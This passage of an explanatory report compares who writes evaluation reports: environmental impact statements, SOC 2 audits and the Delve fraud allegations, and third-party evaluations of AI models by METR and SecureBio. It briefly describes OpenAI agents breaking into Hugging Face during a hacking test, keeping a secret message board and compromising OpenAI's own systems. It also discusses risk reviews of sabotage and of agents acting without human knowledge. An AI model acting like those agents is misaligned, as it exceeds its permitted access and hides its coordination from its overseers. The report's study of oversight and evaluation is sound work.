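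The rules later became more permissive. Regulations from 1978 required the agency, or a contractor it selected, to write the impact statement, and the contractor had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome. In 2020 new regulations let applicants write the statements under the agency's direction. Congress made this permanent in 2023 with 42 U.S.C. 4336a, which requires agencies to have procedures that allow a project's sponsor to prepare the statement under agency supervision. The agency must then "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents.

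That part of the statute survived the changes of 2025. In February the White House's Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw its national regulations, effective in April, and left agencies to write their own procedures. The withdrawn regulations had required agencies to name the people who prepared a statement and the people who independently evaluated it. The statute does not require this, so how much a reader learns about the evaluation now depends on the agency.

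Two other changes in 2025 may weaken the checks on sponsors' drafts. A law passed in July lets sponsors pay 125% of the expected cost of preparing or supervising the document in return for a faster review, with a limit of one year for an impact statement. And in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on the content of these statements. A flawed statement does not necessarily invalidate the approval, at least without reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller analysis. An opponent who finds that an agency barely read the sponsor's draft could therefore convince a court that the statement is flawed and still fail to overturn the approval.

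The American system is better than BfR's practice in one important respect, because the law openly permits the applicant to write the draft and holds a named agency responsible for it. Neither system guarantees that readers can see what the official reviewers tested or changed. UBA came closer to showing this in its part of the glyphosate report, where it described the applicants' method of rating studies, explained its own method and scored each study itself. An American agency could do something similar by publishing the sponsor's draft with the agency's changes marked, along with a list of the calculations it had repeated.

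## Commercial audits and the rule against auditing one's own work

Commercial auditors, unlike pesticide regulators, work under rules that specify who writes each part of a report. The company under audit pays the auditor and may describe its own systems, but the auditor must do the testing and write the conclusions.

### Who writes which part

An audit is one kind of assurance engagement. Management makes a claim, and an outside accountant gathers evidence about it and signs an opinion for other people to use. Suppose a payroll company wants a bank as a customer, and the bank wants to know that its employees' details will be safe. The payroll company describes its systems and states in writing that its safeguards work. The auditor decides how to test this. To check whether people lose access when they leave, she might pick 25 former employees and look up when the company closed each account.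 She records what she found and gives an opinion on the safeguards as a whole.

In the US, technology companies usually commission a SOC 2 report for this purpose. Certified public accountants perform the examinations under the standards of the AICPA, their professional body, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A Type I report covers the design of the safeguards, or "controls", on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

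*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post that accuses the compliance company Delve of fraud, describes the usual division of authorship. This description is uncontroversial.

| Part of a SOC 2 report | Proper author |
|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor |
| Management's assertion that the description is accurate and the controls work | Company, often using the auditor's template |
| Description of the system | Company |
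| List of controls | Company, often with an adviser or software supplier |
| Tests of the controls, and their results | Auditor |
| Other information, such as an explanation of a failed control | Company |

The timing of an audit report matters as well as its authorship. According to *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, a statement by the accounting firm Boulay, AICPA standards require independent testing before the auditor issues a report. If an auditor writes "no exceptions noted" before looking at any evidence, the statement is not a finding, even though that section is the auditor's to write.

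### Independence rules

Auditors must also be careful about drafting material that the client is responsible for, because they would then be auditing their own work. For companies that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main provision is Rule 2-01. Under this rule, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge objectively and impartially. In applying this test, the SEC considers whether an arrangement makes accountants audit their own work or act as the client's management. The rule also bars auditors from keeping a client's books or preparing its financial statements, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be audited.

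In December 2014 the SEC sanctioned eight audit firms for preparing the financial statements of brokerage firms they were auditing. The auditors had taken figures from the brokers' own documents and turned them into statements and notes, which breaks the SEC's rule even though the figures were the brokers' own. The rule is stricter than the Australian approach to party experts, under which lawyers could turn Lindy Chen's material into paragraphs because the content was hers.

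If an auditor breaks the rule, the company has not met its legal duty to file accounts audited by an independent accountant, even if every figure is correct, and it may need another firm to audit them again. The SEC can also censure the auditor or ban them from practising before it.

The AICPA's code, which covers private companies and SOC 2 work, is more flexible. It treats self-review as a threat to independence because accountants may rely on their own earlier work without evaluating it properly. An accountant may help a private client prepare its financial statements if the client's management takes responsibility for them and has someone competent to oversee the work. If safeguards can't reduce the threat to an acceptable level, the accountant must not give an opinion. State licensing boards can discipline accountants who give one anyway.

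When a client or its supplier writes the auditor's part, the auditor is adopting somebody else's conclusions, so "self-review" does not quite describe the problem. The more direct breach is that the auditor did not do the work described in the opinion. The auditor may also lack independence, particularly if it depends on the supplier for business.

That dependence has become a concern because many companies now prepare for SOC 2 audits using software from suppliers that also introduce them to auditors. An auditor who gets hundreds of clients from one supplier has a strong reason not to upset it. In April 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warned accountants to examine closely the terms of their contracts with these suppliers.

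### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells this kind of software. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it after dropping out of MIT, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Delve had an interest in the audit's result even though it was not the company under audit, because it promised clients fast compliance and a failed audit would have hurt sales.

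In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been publicly accessible. It also claimed that Delve had generated the reports itself. DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of those clients, published a longer accusation in March 2026, with links to copies of the documents.

Delve has acknowledged that the spreadsheet is its own. In a December email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik told clients that a document with links to draft audit reports had become public through human error. In April he called it "our audit tracking spreadsheet". The dispute is therefore mainly about what the documents prove, although Delve has not confirmed that every copy in circulation is authentic.

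DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 259 of them Type II. Some were drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results, although the clients had not yet supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram.

All 259 Type II reports also stated that the same four controls could not be tested because the client had had no security incident, cyber incident, significant change in key staff or departing customer during the period. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report. A single report would not have seemed strange, since many small companies go three months without losing a customer. The pattern appeared only when somebody compared hundreds of confidential reports.

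Other details suggest that software filled in a template. Someone had typed "sdf" into the spreadsheet as a company name, and the same letters turned up in a draft report. Another draft had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

Corporate Compliance Insights reported the most widely repeated claim, that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver's main evidence for this was a search for particular sentences, which appeared in 492 or 493 files. The figure is less damaging than it sounds because the matches show a shared template, and some of the matching text was in the system description, where a client may use a supplier's wording if it is accurate. The identical test results are much harder to explain.

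### Delve's answer

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. Delve says it collects the client's information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the client to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also says that the templates come from the auditors, and that similar wording is normal because clients adopt standard sets of controls.

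Standard controls would explain why hundreds of reports list the same safeguards, but not why 259 companies got the same results. By Delve's own account, the draft also came before the testing, but Delve doesn't mention whether the draft already contained results and an opinion.

One possible innocent explanation is that the auditors supplied standard results as placeholders, intending to replace them after testing. If so, the final reports should sometimes differ from the drafts. DeepDelver claims they never do, and that in one company's report the only change was the auditor's digital signature. But the post shows this comparison for only a few companies, and an auditor could in principle test everything and find nothing to change. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which should record who tested what, when, and on which sample.

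DeepDelver's anonymity and the obvious anger of the post are reasons for caution. But DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when its customers received false answers. People seldom invent such things about themselves, so the admission makes DeepDelver's claim to have been a Delve client more believable, but it doesn't show what the auditors did.

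On this evidence, at least some drafts probably contained the auditor's conclusions before any testing. It is much less certain that the auditors then signed without testing, and nobody has proved fraud. On 9 April 2026, The Tech reported accusations and denials, but no finding by a court or regulator.

### What the people involved did

Delve's tone changed in April, when Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, admitted that the company had fallen short of its standards as it grew, and offered all active customers a free re-audit. Delve also removed some audit firms from its network and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The same statement accused the attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences and stealing its data for a smear campaign.

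The offer isn't an admission, because a company might pay for new audits to calm its customers even if the old ones were sound. But Kaushik had assured clients in December that the leak did not affect the validity of their reports, and by April he evidently thought that assurance was no longer enough.

DeepDelver's company took down the Delve web page that advertised its security and stopped relying on Delve for compliance. Scape, another client, stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be true, but it is only management's assertion, the part of the report that an auditor is supposed to check. Kaushik said that a significant number of customers had begun re-audits.

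Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory. According to The Tech, Kocalar described this as just "parting ways".

The accounting profession responded mainly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check its work. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without using their own judgement. One risk for reviewers to look for is that a firm doesn't design its audits around the individual client. Reviewers can spot this by comparing reports on several clients, which an ordinary reader can't do.

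Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers for companies that read these reports, suggests asking who performed the audit, whether the auditor had a conflict of interest and whether the findings make sense. These questions help, but a buyer with only one polished report could ask them all and still fail to notice that the results were written in advance. Asking how the auditor chose the samples and which dates they covered would probably reveal more.

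### Why the usual remedy is a new audit

A judge controls the evidence in a case and so can exclude an expert's report, but nobody has that power over a SOC 2 report. Many businesses may hold copies, and each decides for itself whether to trust the supplier. Most of them also want to know whether the supplier is secure now, which a new auditor can find out. Throwing out the old report would leave them with no information and would treat a company with good security the same as one with none.

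A corrected report is enough if the auditor did the tests but described them wrongly. If the auditor never did the tests or was not independent, the audit must be repeated, because there is no valid work for a corrected report to describe. Under US professional standards, an auditor who later learns of facts that might have changed the report must respond, normally by getting the client to inform readers and issuing a corrected report. If the client refuses, the auditor may have to withdraw the opinion and warn known readers directly.

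Withdrawal works less well for SOC 2 reports than for published accounts. Companies share SOC 2 reports privately with customers, so the auditor may not know who has a copy. The auditor must then rely on the client to warn those customers, though the client has the most to lose by doing so.

In May 2024 the SEC permanently suspended the audit firm BF Borgers over audits connected with more than 1,500 filings. The firm's staff had reused old working papers and changed the dates. SEC staff did not require every client to amend its past filings just because of the suspension. But any new annual report needed an acceptable auditor for each year of accounts it contained, including years BF Borgers had already audited. Clients therefore had to find new auditors and pay to have some years audited again, whether or not they had known about the misconduct.

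A re-audit can't always make up for a flawed audit. Accounting records usually survive, so a new firm can audit last year's figures. Some security controls also leave a record, such as the date an account was closed. But if nobody held a safety drill in May and the evidence for it was invented, a new auditor in October can only report that the drill is missing. Customers who handed over medical records during those months might never find out how well the supplier protected those records.

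The new auditor also has to start from the company's real systems and choose the tests independently. A re-auditor who relied on pre-filled evidence in Delve's software could make the same mistake as the "cleansing" experts in Ecuador. Delve's free re-audits carry some of this risk because Delve pays for them and chooses the firms in its network. Clients who can afford it would do better to hire an auditor with no business ties to Delve.

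## How much AI developers shape third-party evaluations of their models

AI developers also ask for third-party evaluations, in which an outside organisation tests an AI model or reviews its developer's safety claims. Accountants have professional rules on which parts of an audit report the auditor must write, but these organisations have mostly negotiated this with one developer at a time, and the terms have varied a lot.

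Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, because it has published the terms of several of its evaluations. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work. But companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, give it free access to their models.

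There are four main arrangements, listed here from the most developer influence over the published text to the least:

| Who writes the text | Example | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| The developer summarises the outsider's tests | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 | The whole summary |
| The developer writes a risk report and the outsider reviews it | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | The report, and whether the review may appear |
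| The outsider writes, but the developer must approve | METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Anything that depends on non-public information |
| The outsider writes, and the developer has no right of approval | METR's Frontier Risk Report | Only the disclosure of its own non-public information |

A right of approval is a contractual power to block a publication or change it. It is stronger than an accuracy review, which only lets the developer point out factual errors or confidential material.

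### When the developer summarises the tests

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's abilities, its risks and the safety tests behind its release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has a section on METR's evaluation, and METR also published its own report. When a commenter asked for more detail about which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Lucas Sato of METR replied that OpenAI's card was clearer on this point.

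A developer's summary can therefore be accurate and useful, and readers know who wrote it because the developer's name is on the card. But the summary can still mislead them by leaving things out. Suppose an outside evaluator finds no sign that a model could help build a weapon, but warns that it had only three days to look. The developer could quote the finding accurately and omit the warning.

Readers can tell whether a developer has skewed an outside evaluator's findings only if the evaluator also publishes something. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

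### When the outsider reviews the developer's own report

Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company chooses the evidence, and METR comments on the evidence and the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR.

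The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, gives the best account of how developers shape these evaluations. Anthropic sent METR a draft of its report on 11 February 2026. A small METR team could comment in the document and talk to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and it asked about more than two dozen points. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report in response and shared the new version on 3 March. On 4 March, METR submitted two reviews for Anthropic's approval, one for each version of the report.

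After the revision, METR dropped two objections it had rated significant and six it had rated minor. That is a good result if Anthropic fixed the problems, but readers of the final review alone could not tell how many problems the first draft had, so METR listed the objections it had removed.

METR dropped or downgraded some objections because of explanations Anthropic gave it in private, which the public can't check. It marked the objections it dropped for this reason as resolved by private correspondence, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

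Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. The veto gave it more power than OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR was only commenting on Anthropic's text. Anthropic let METR talk publicly about the review while it was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR hopes to limit developers' powers to redactions in future.

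Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its veto to suppress criticism. The only change METR reported was that it rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. The published review even mentions that Anthropic privately admitted one set of its experiments had methodological problems, and that METR had become slightly more worried that other experiments did too.

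The review also shows how a developer can slant a report without writing anything false. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in which none of the 16 participants thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally given more positive answers, and had changed their minds only after Anthropic followed up. METR could object because Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in its system card. Reviewers are much less likely to spot an omission that the developer has not disclosed anywhere.

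METR (2026) was more critical in its next review, in May, of a section on whether AI could automate research and development. It called the section's evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests. It again wrote an original review and a version updated to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it published both. It recommended that readers use the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first written it.

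Publishing both versions is a simple remedy for one of the main problems with developer feedback, because anyone can compare them. It doesn't help with evidence that neither version contains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the section still relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as the company's internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. The public can't check such evidence even when nothing in a report is redacted.

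### When the developer must approve the outsider's report

METR wrote its own report on GPT-5 in August 2025, but OpenAI reviewed it before publication. Sato later listed what METR had redacted: details and specific wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

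The list helps readers judge whether the redactions cover trade secrets or bad news. They seem more likely to cover trade secrets, although the wording of the assurances could matter to a reader who wants to know exactly what OpenAI promised.

The terms for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were similar. In a note on independence, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and that conclusions about safety or risk would not need its approval. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

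The contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did. METR could publish anything that depended only on information now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A developer can reasonably check that an outsider isn't about to publish its trade secrets, but having a communications team do it is odder, since the company's lawyers and engineers are better placed to recognise a secret. An informal understanding is also least reliable when the stakes are high. If METR had found something alarming in OpenAI's private records just before a launch, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to invoke the contract. The dispute over the Wells report showed that a claim of independence can mean very little without a contract to support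 it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their terms gave OpenAI some control over the report, but less than a right to approve it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the research organisation METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for another, Redwood Research, and was on contract to METR.

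OpenAI had a lot of influence over the report before anyone began writing it. On 29 July, it agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was worth asking, but the answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the people who designed the test. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

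OpenAI also set the dates the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July, but according to Wijk and colleagues the period began on 26 June. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, so this difference matters little. The end date is more important because the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

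A party that supplies all the data can shape a report by choosing what to hand over. For their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they recorded the limitations in their early drafts, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether this was enough, the investigators picked 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated from this that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages.

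OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that wasn't public. Since almost all the evidence came from inside OpenAI, this was close to a right of approval over the details. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking them as paraphrases.

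OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the report in response. Two months earlier, METR had reported no changes of tone in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The English guidance on experts allows requests that improve accuracy or clarity, but doesn't mention emphasis or tone. Changes of emphasis can make the same facts sound better or worse, and readers who haven't seen the edits can't tell which effect these had.

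Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admitted that this had affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum disagreed about *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators again. This commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their access turned out to be insufficient. A third was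 glad to have more than the company's own account, despite the limits.

The first commenter is right that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill, as they admitted. But the report still had some independence, since the investigators wrote it, disclosed the terms and described a serious failure at OpenAI in detail. Their account of the failure is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because OpenAI had already disclosed the agents' secret message board at a security conference on 5 August. The report is probably best described as an outside investigation of questions that OpenAI had agreed to answer.

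### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026, and no developer had the right to approve it. The report covers the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might start operating without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

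METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, it sent them a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for approval. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information, which was close to an ordinary accuracy review.

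In a footnote, METR calls these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements but warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

A company could leave the exercise at any point before it approved the use of any non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. The order of the steps suggests that a company could read its own private report before deciding whether to stay. There is no sign that any company left after reading its report, but the public could not have known if one had, and the option could bias the exercise towards companies with good results. A litigant can often quietly drop a party expert who gives an unfavorable opinion. Readers expect this in a lawsuit, but may not expect companies to have a similar option in an industry-wide safety report.

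Publishing a list of the companies that had agreed to take part, before the work began, would largely solve the problem. Companies might then be more reluctant to volunteer, which is presumably why METR gave them the option to withdraw without disclosure. That was probably a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, since a report on four companies is more useful than a stricter process that nobody joins. The option is much harder to justify once companies start to advertise their participation.

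Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But it acknowledges in a footnote that they removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

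Both statements can be true, because a conclusion can hold without some of its supporting evidence. The reader still has less evidence than METR had and can't see where the gaps are. Marking each gap with a neutral phrase such as "detail removed at a company's request" would reveal very little and would let readers judge how much was missing.

METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with developers.

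A careful author would leave out a claim that is weak and irrelevant. But if METR was less strict about flattering claims, the report would be slightly too kind to the companies even if every sentence were accurate. A commenter under METR's post thought the underlying problem was that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Auditors who get most of their clients from one software supplier are in a similar position, though they also depend on that supplier for income.

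Even so, these terms are much better for readers than a right of approval. A developer who disliked METR's conclusions could complain about them and remove some of the supporting detail, but couldn't stop METR from publishing them once the developer had approved its own facts. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should be told.

### Terms that remain unclear

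METR's terms have not improved steadily. OpenAI had a right of approval over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, about five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report. A developer that accepts strict terms for one report may not accept them for the next.

METR's *Featured Research* labels each project either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", but these labels are little help in judging a company's influence. The Frontier Risk Report, the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation and the Hugging Face investigation are all labelled "Partnership", although OpenAI could legally block some conclusions in one of them and had no right to approve another. Readers have to look in the notes and appendices for these details.

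METR also lists a second risk assessment exercise, for August to October 2026, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September and marked as a partnership. Searches found no published terms for either, so it isn't clear whether the new exercise kept the silent exit or whether Anthropic had to approve the evaluation.

The projects with no company involvement include METR's 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese AI models. An evaluator that works without the developer has no agreement with it limiting what can be published, but also lacks access to the internal records and unreleased models that made the Frontier Risk Report possible.

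### SecureBio's rules and a test the developer couldn't see

SecureBio's published general principles for all its assessments build on a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its public reports. Developers see each report before publication and may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.

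SecureBio also redacts information that could help someone cause harm, and discloses whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. If it thinks it had too little access to a model, it says so in the report. It publishes corrections when it finds mistakes or changes its mind.

SecureBio's rules are clearer than most of METR's terms, partly because they exist before any negotiation begins. A developer that wants more control has to ask for an exception. But SecureBio wrote this account of its own practice, and checking how well it keeps to the rules when a developer objects would require contracts or drafts. Confidential information and unfavourable findings can also be hard to tell apart, since a developer may honestly regard a bad test result as commercially sensitive.

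Unlike METR, SecureBio sometimes asks companies to pay the costs of an assessment. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it discloses whether it received funding. Neither approach makes the evaluator completely independent of developers. METR doesn't need their fees, but it still needs access to their models.

A developer could also influence an evaluation without controlling the report's text, by learning the test questions and preparing its model for them. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and gives developers only overall scores so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks.

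The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has tried a technical version of this idea. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that kept AVERI's questions and the model's internal data confidential. Both sides could approve the software before the encrypted material went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. This greatly limits a developer's ability to influence the results. The enclave doesn't determine who writes the report on those results, so an evaluator would still need terms like SecureBio's.

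### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test its safety claims with their own methods. They can also supplement its staff with expertise it lacks, for example by designing tests for internal use.

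METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are examples of confirmation, while its evaluations of OpenAI's models used its own methods. In supplementation, the outsider works more like a consultant. A developer can legitimately control a consultant's report, as long as it doesn't later present the work to the public as an independent check.

The companies' main concern is security. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need and requiring them to protect trade secrets and confidential data. It also wants assessors to be independent enough to challenge the developer's assumptions. These aims can conflict, because assessors who see only what the developer considers necessary may never learn about the assumption that most needs challenging. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, needed about 1,000 transcripts beyond those OpenAI first selected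 for them.

The Forum's account mostly covers how to run an assessment. It does not settle who should draft the assessor's report or who may approve it, though it lists rules for sharing findings as something the industry still needs to develop. It presents its recommendations as emerging practice among member companies, not fixed standards, so they give an assessor little to rely on in a dispute over wording.

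### Whether any developer has secretly written an evaluation

None of these evaluations, reviews and statements of terms shows a developer secretly writing an outsider's report. In the METR cases, METR or its contractors wrote the text, the developer commented on it or removed parts of it, and METR told readers about the arrangement. Disclosed review of this kind can weaken a report, but it is not ghostwriting, and treating the two as the same would discourage evaluators from publishing their terms.

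The lack of a known case of a developer secretly drafting a third-party evaluation is only weak evidence that it has never happened. These projects are few, and most of the information about them comes from the evaluators. A secretly drafted evaluation could look much like an honest one, just as the Cabrera report looked like the expert's own work until American courts obtained the consultants' files.

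Developers may have less reason to ghostwrite than the plaintiffs in Ecuador did, since they can openly get much of what ghostwriting would give them. They can choose the questions and the data, insist on a right of approval, or write the report themselves and invite comments. But a developer that can't find an outsider willing to accept such terms might still be tempted to ghostwrite, especially if customers or regulators started demanding an outside evaluation.

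The methods that exposed copying elsewhere would also work for AI evaluations. Someone could compare an evaluation with the developer's own documents, as Weber and Burtscher-Schaden did with the glyphosate report, or look for the same unusual sentences in evaluations by different organisations. The evaluator's early drafts would be even better evidence. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports already let readers see part of the drafting history.

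The closest these cases come to undisclosed drafting is a much smaller gap in disclosure. Readers of the Hugging Face report know that OpenAI's feedback led to changes of emphasis and tone, but if the investigators adopted a sentence OpenAI had suggested, readers could not identify it.

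## What AI audit laws and standards say about who writes the report

Evaluators such as METR have mostly had to negotiate their terms with each developer. Lawmakers in Illinois, California and the European Union have set some terms in advance, and evaluators, researchers and government institutes have proposed standards. Nearly all of these laws and proposals require the auditor or evaluator to be independent, or at least to disclose its ties to the developer, but very few directly address who writes the report.

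### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Illinois went further by making developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later.

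The audit requirement covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon that seriously injures or kills more than 50 people. Once a year the auditor checks whether the company has complied with these and related duties.

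The act lists ten topics for the framework but leaves most of the content to the developer. The developer therefore partly sets the standard for its own audit, and an honest auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. This isn't ghostwriting, because everyone knows who wrote the framework.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but an ordinary fee evidently isn't one, so an auditor that earned most of its income from one developer might still qualify.

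The act states that the third party "shall produce a report". The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

A court would probably conclude that an auditor who merely signed the developer's text had not produced the report. The case is harder when an auditor checks a developer's draft, changes a few paragraphs and adopts the rest. A developer could argue that this counts as producing a report, much as some American judges have accepted reports drafted by lawyers when the party's expert contributed enough of the substance. This argument would be harder to make under California's law on medical evaluators, which lists the work that the doctor must do personally.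 The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which might specify what an auditor must do personally, but it doesn't name the standards.

The act also does not expressly require the auditor to disclose what the developer wrote or changed. It might do so indirectly, because the auditor must list "the personnel involved in the audit" in the report and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. A developer's employee who drafted some of the findings was involved in the audit in the ordinary sense and had an obvious conflict. But a court could read the phrase as covering only the auditor's team, and then the employee's name would not appear.

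When a large developer releases a new model, Illinois law requires it to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in its own risk assessments. The law is less clear about disclosing a developer's involvement in a third party's report.

### What Illinois readers and officials will see

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This requirement improves on METR's Frontier Risk Report, from which companies could remove details without marking the omissions.

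The act doesn't specify who writes the summary. The developer has to publish it and will probably write it too, and many people will read nothing else. A summary could accurately report that the auditor found substantial compliance but leave out a serious warning about the company's internal controls. Careful readers could at least compare the two documents.

Drafts would be much better evidence of ghostwriting than the final report, but the act doesn't require the developer or the auditor to keep them, though auditing standards might. The developer must keep only an unredacted copy of the report, for as long as it has a frontier model deployed plus five years. Any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state are exempt from requests under its freedom of information law. Journalists and researchers therefore couldn't easily do for these audits what Weber and Burtscher-Schaden did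 for the glyphosate assessment.

Employees may be a better source. The act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act and report it to the authorities. This would probably cover a safety researcher who reported that the company had asked them to write the auditor's findings, but probably not someone in the communications team who reported the same request, who would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

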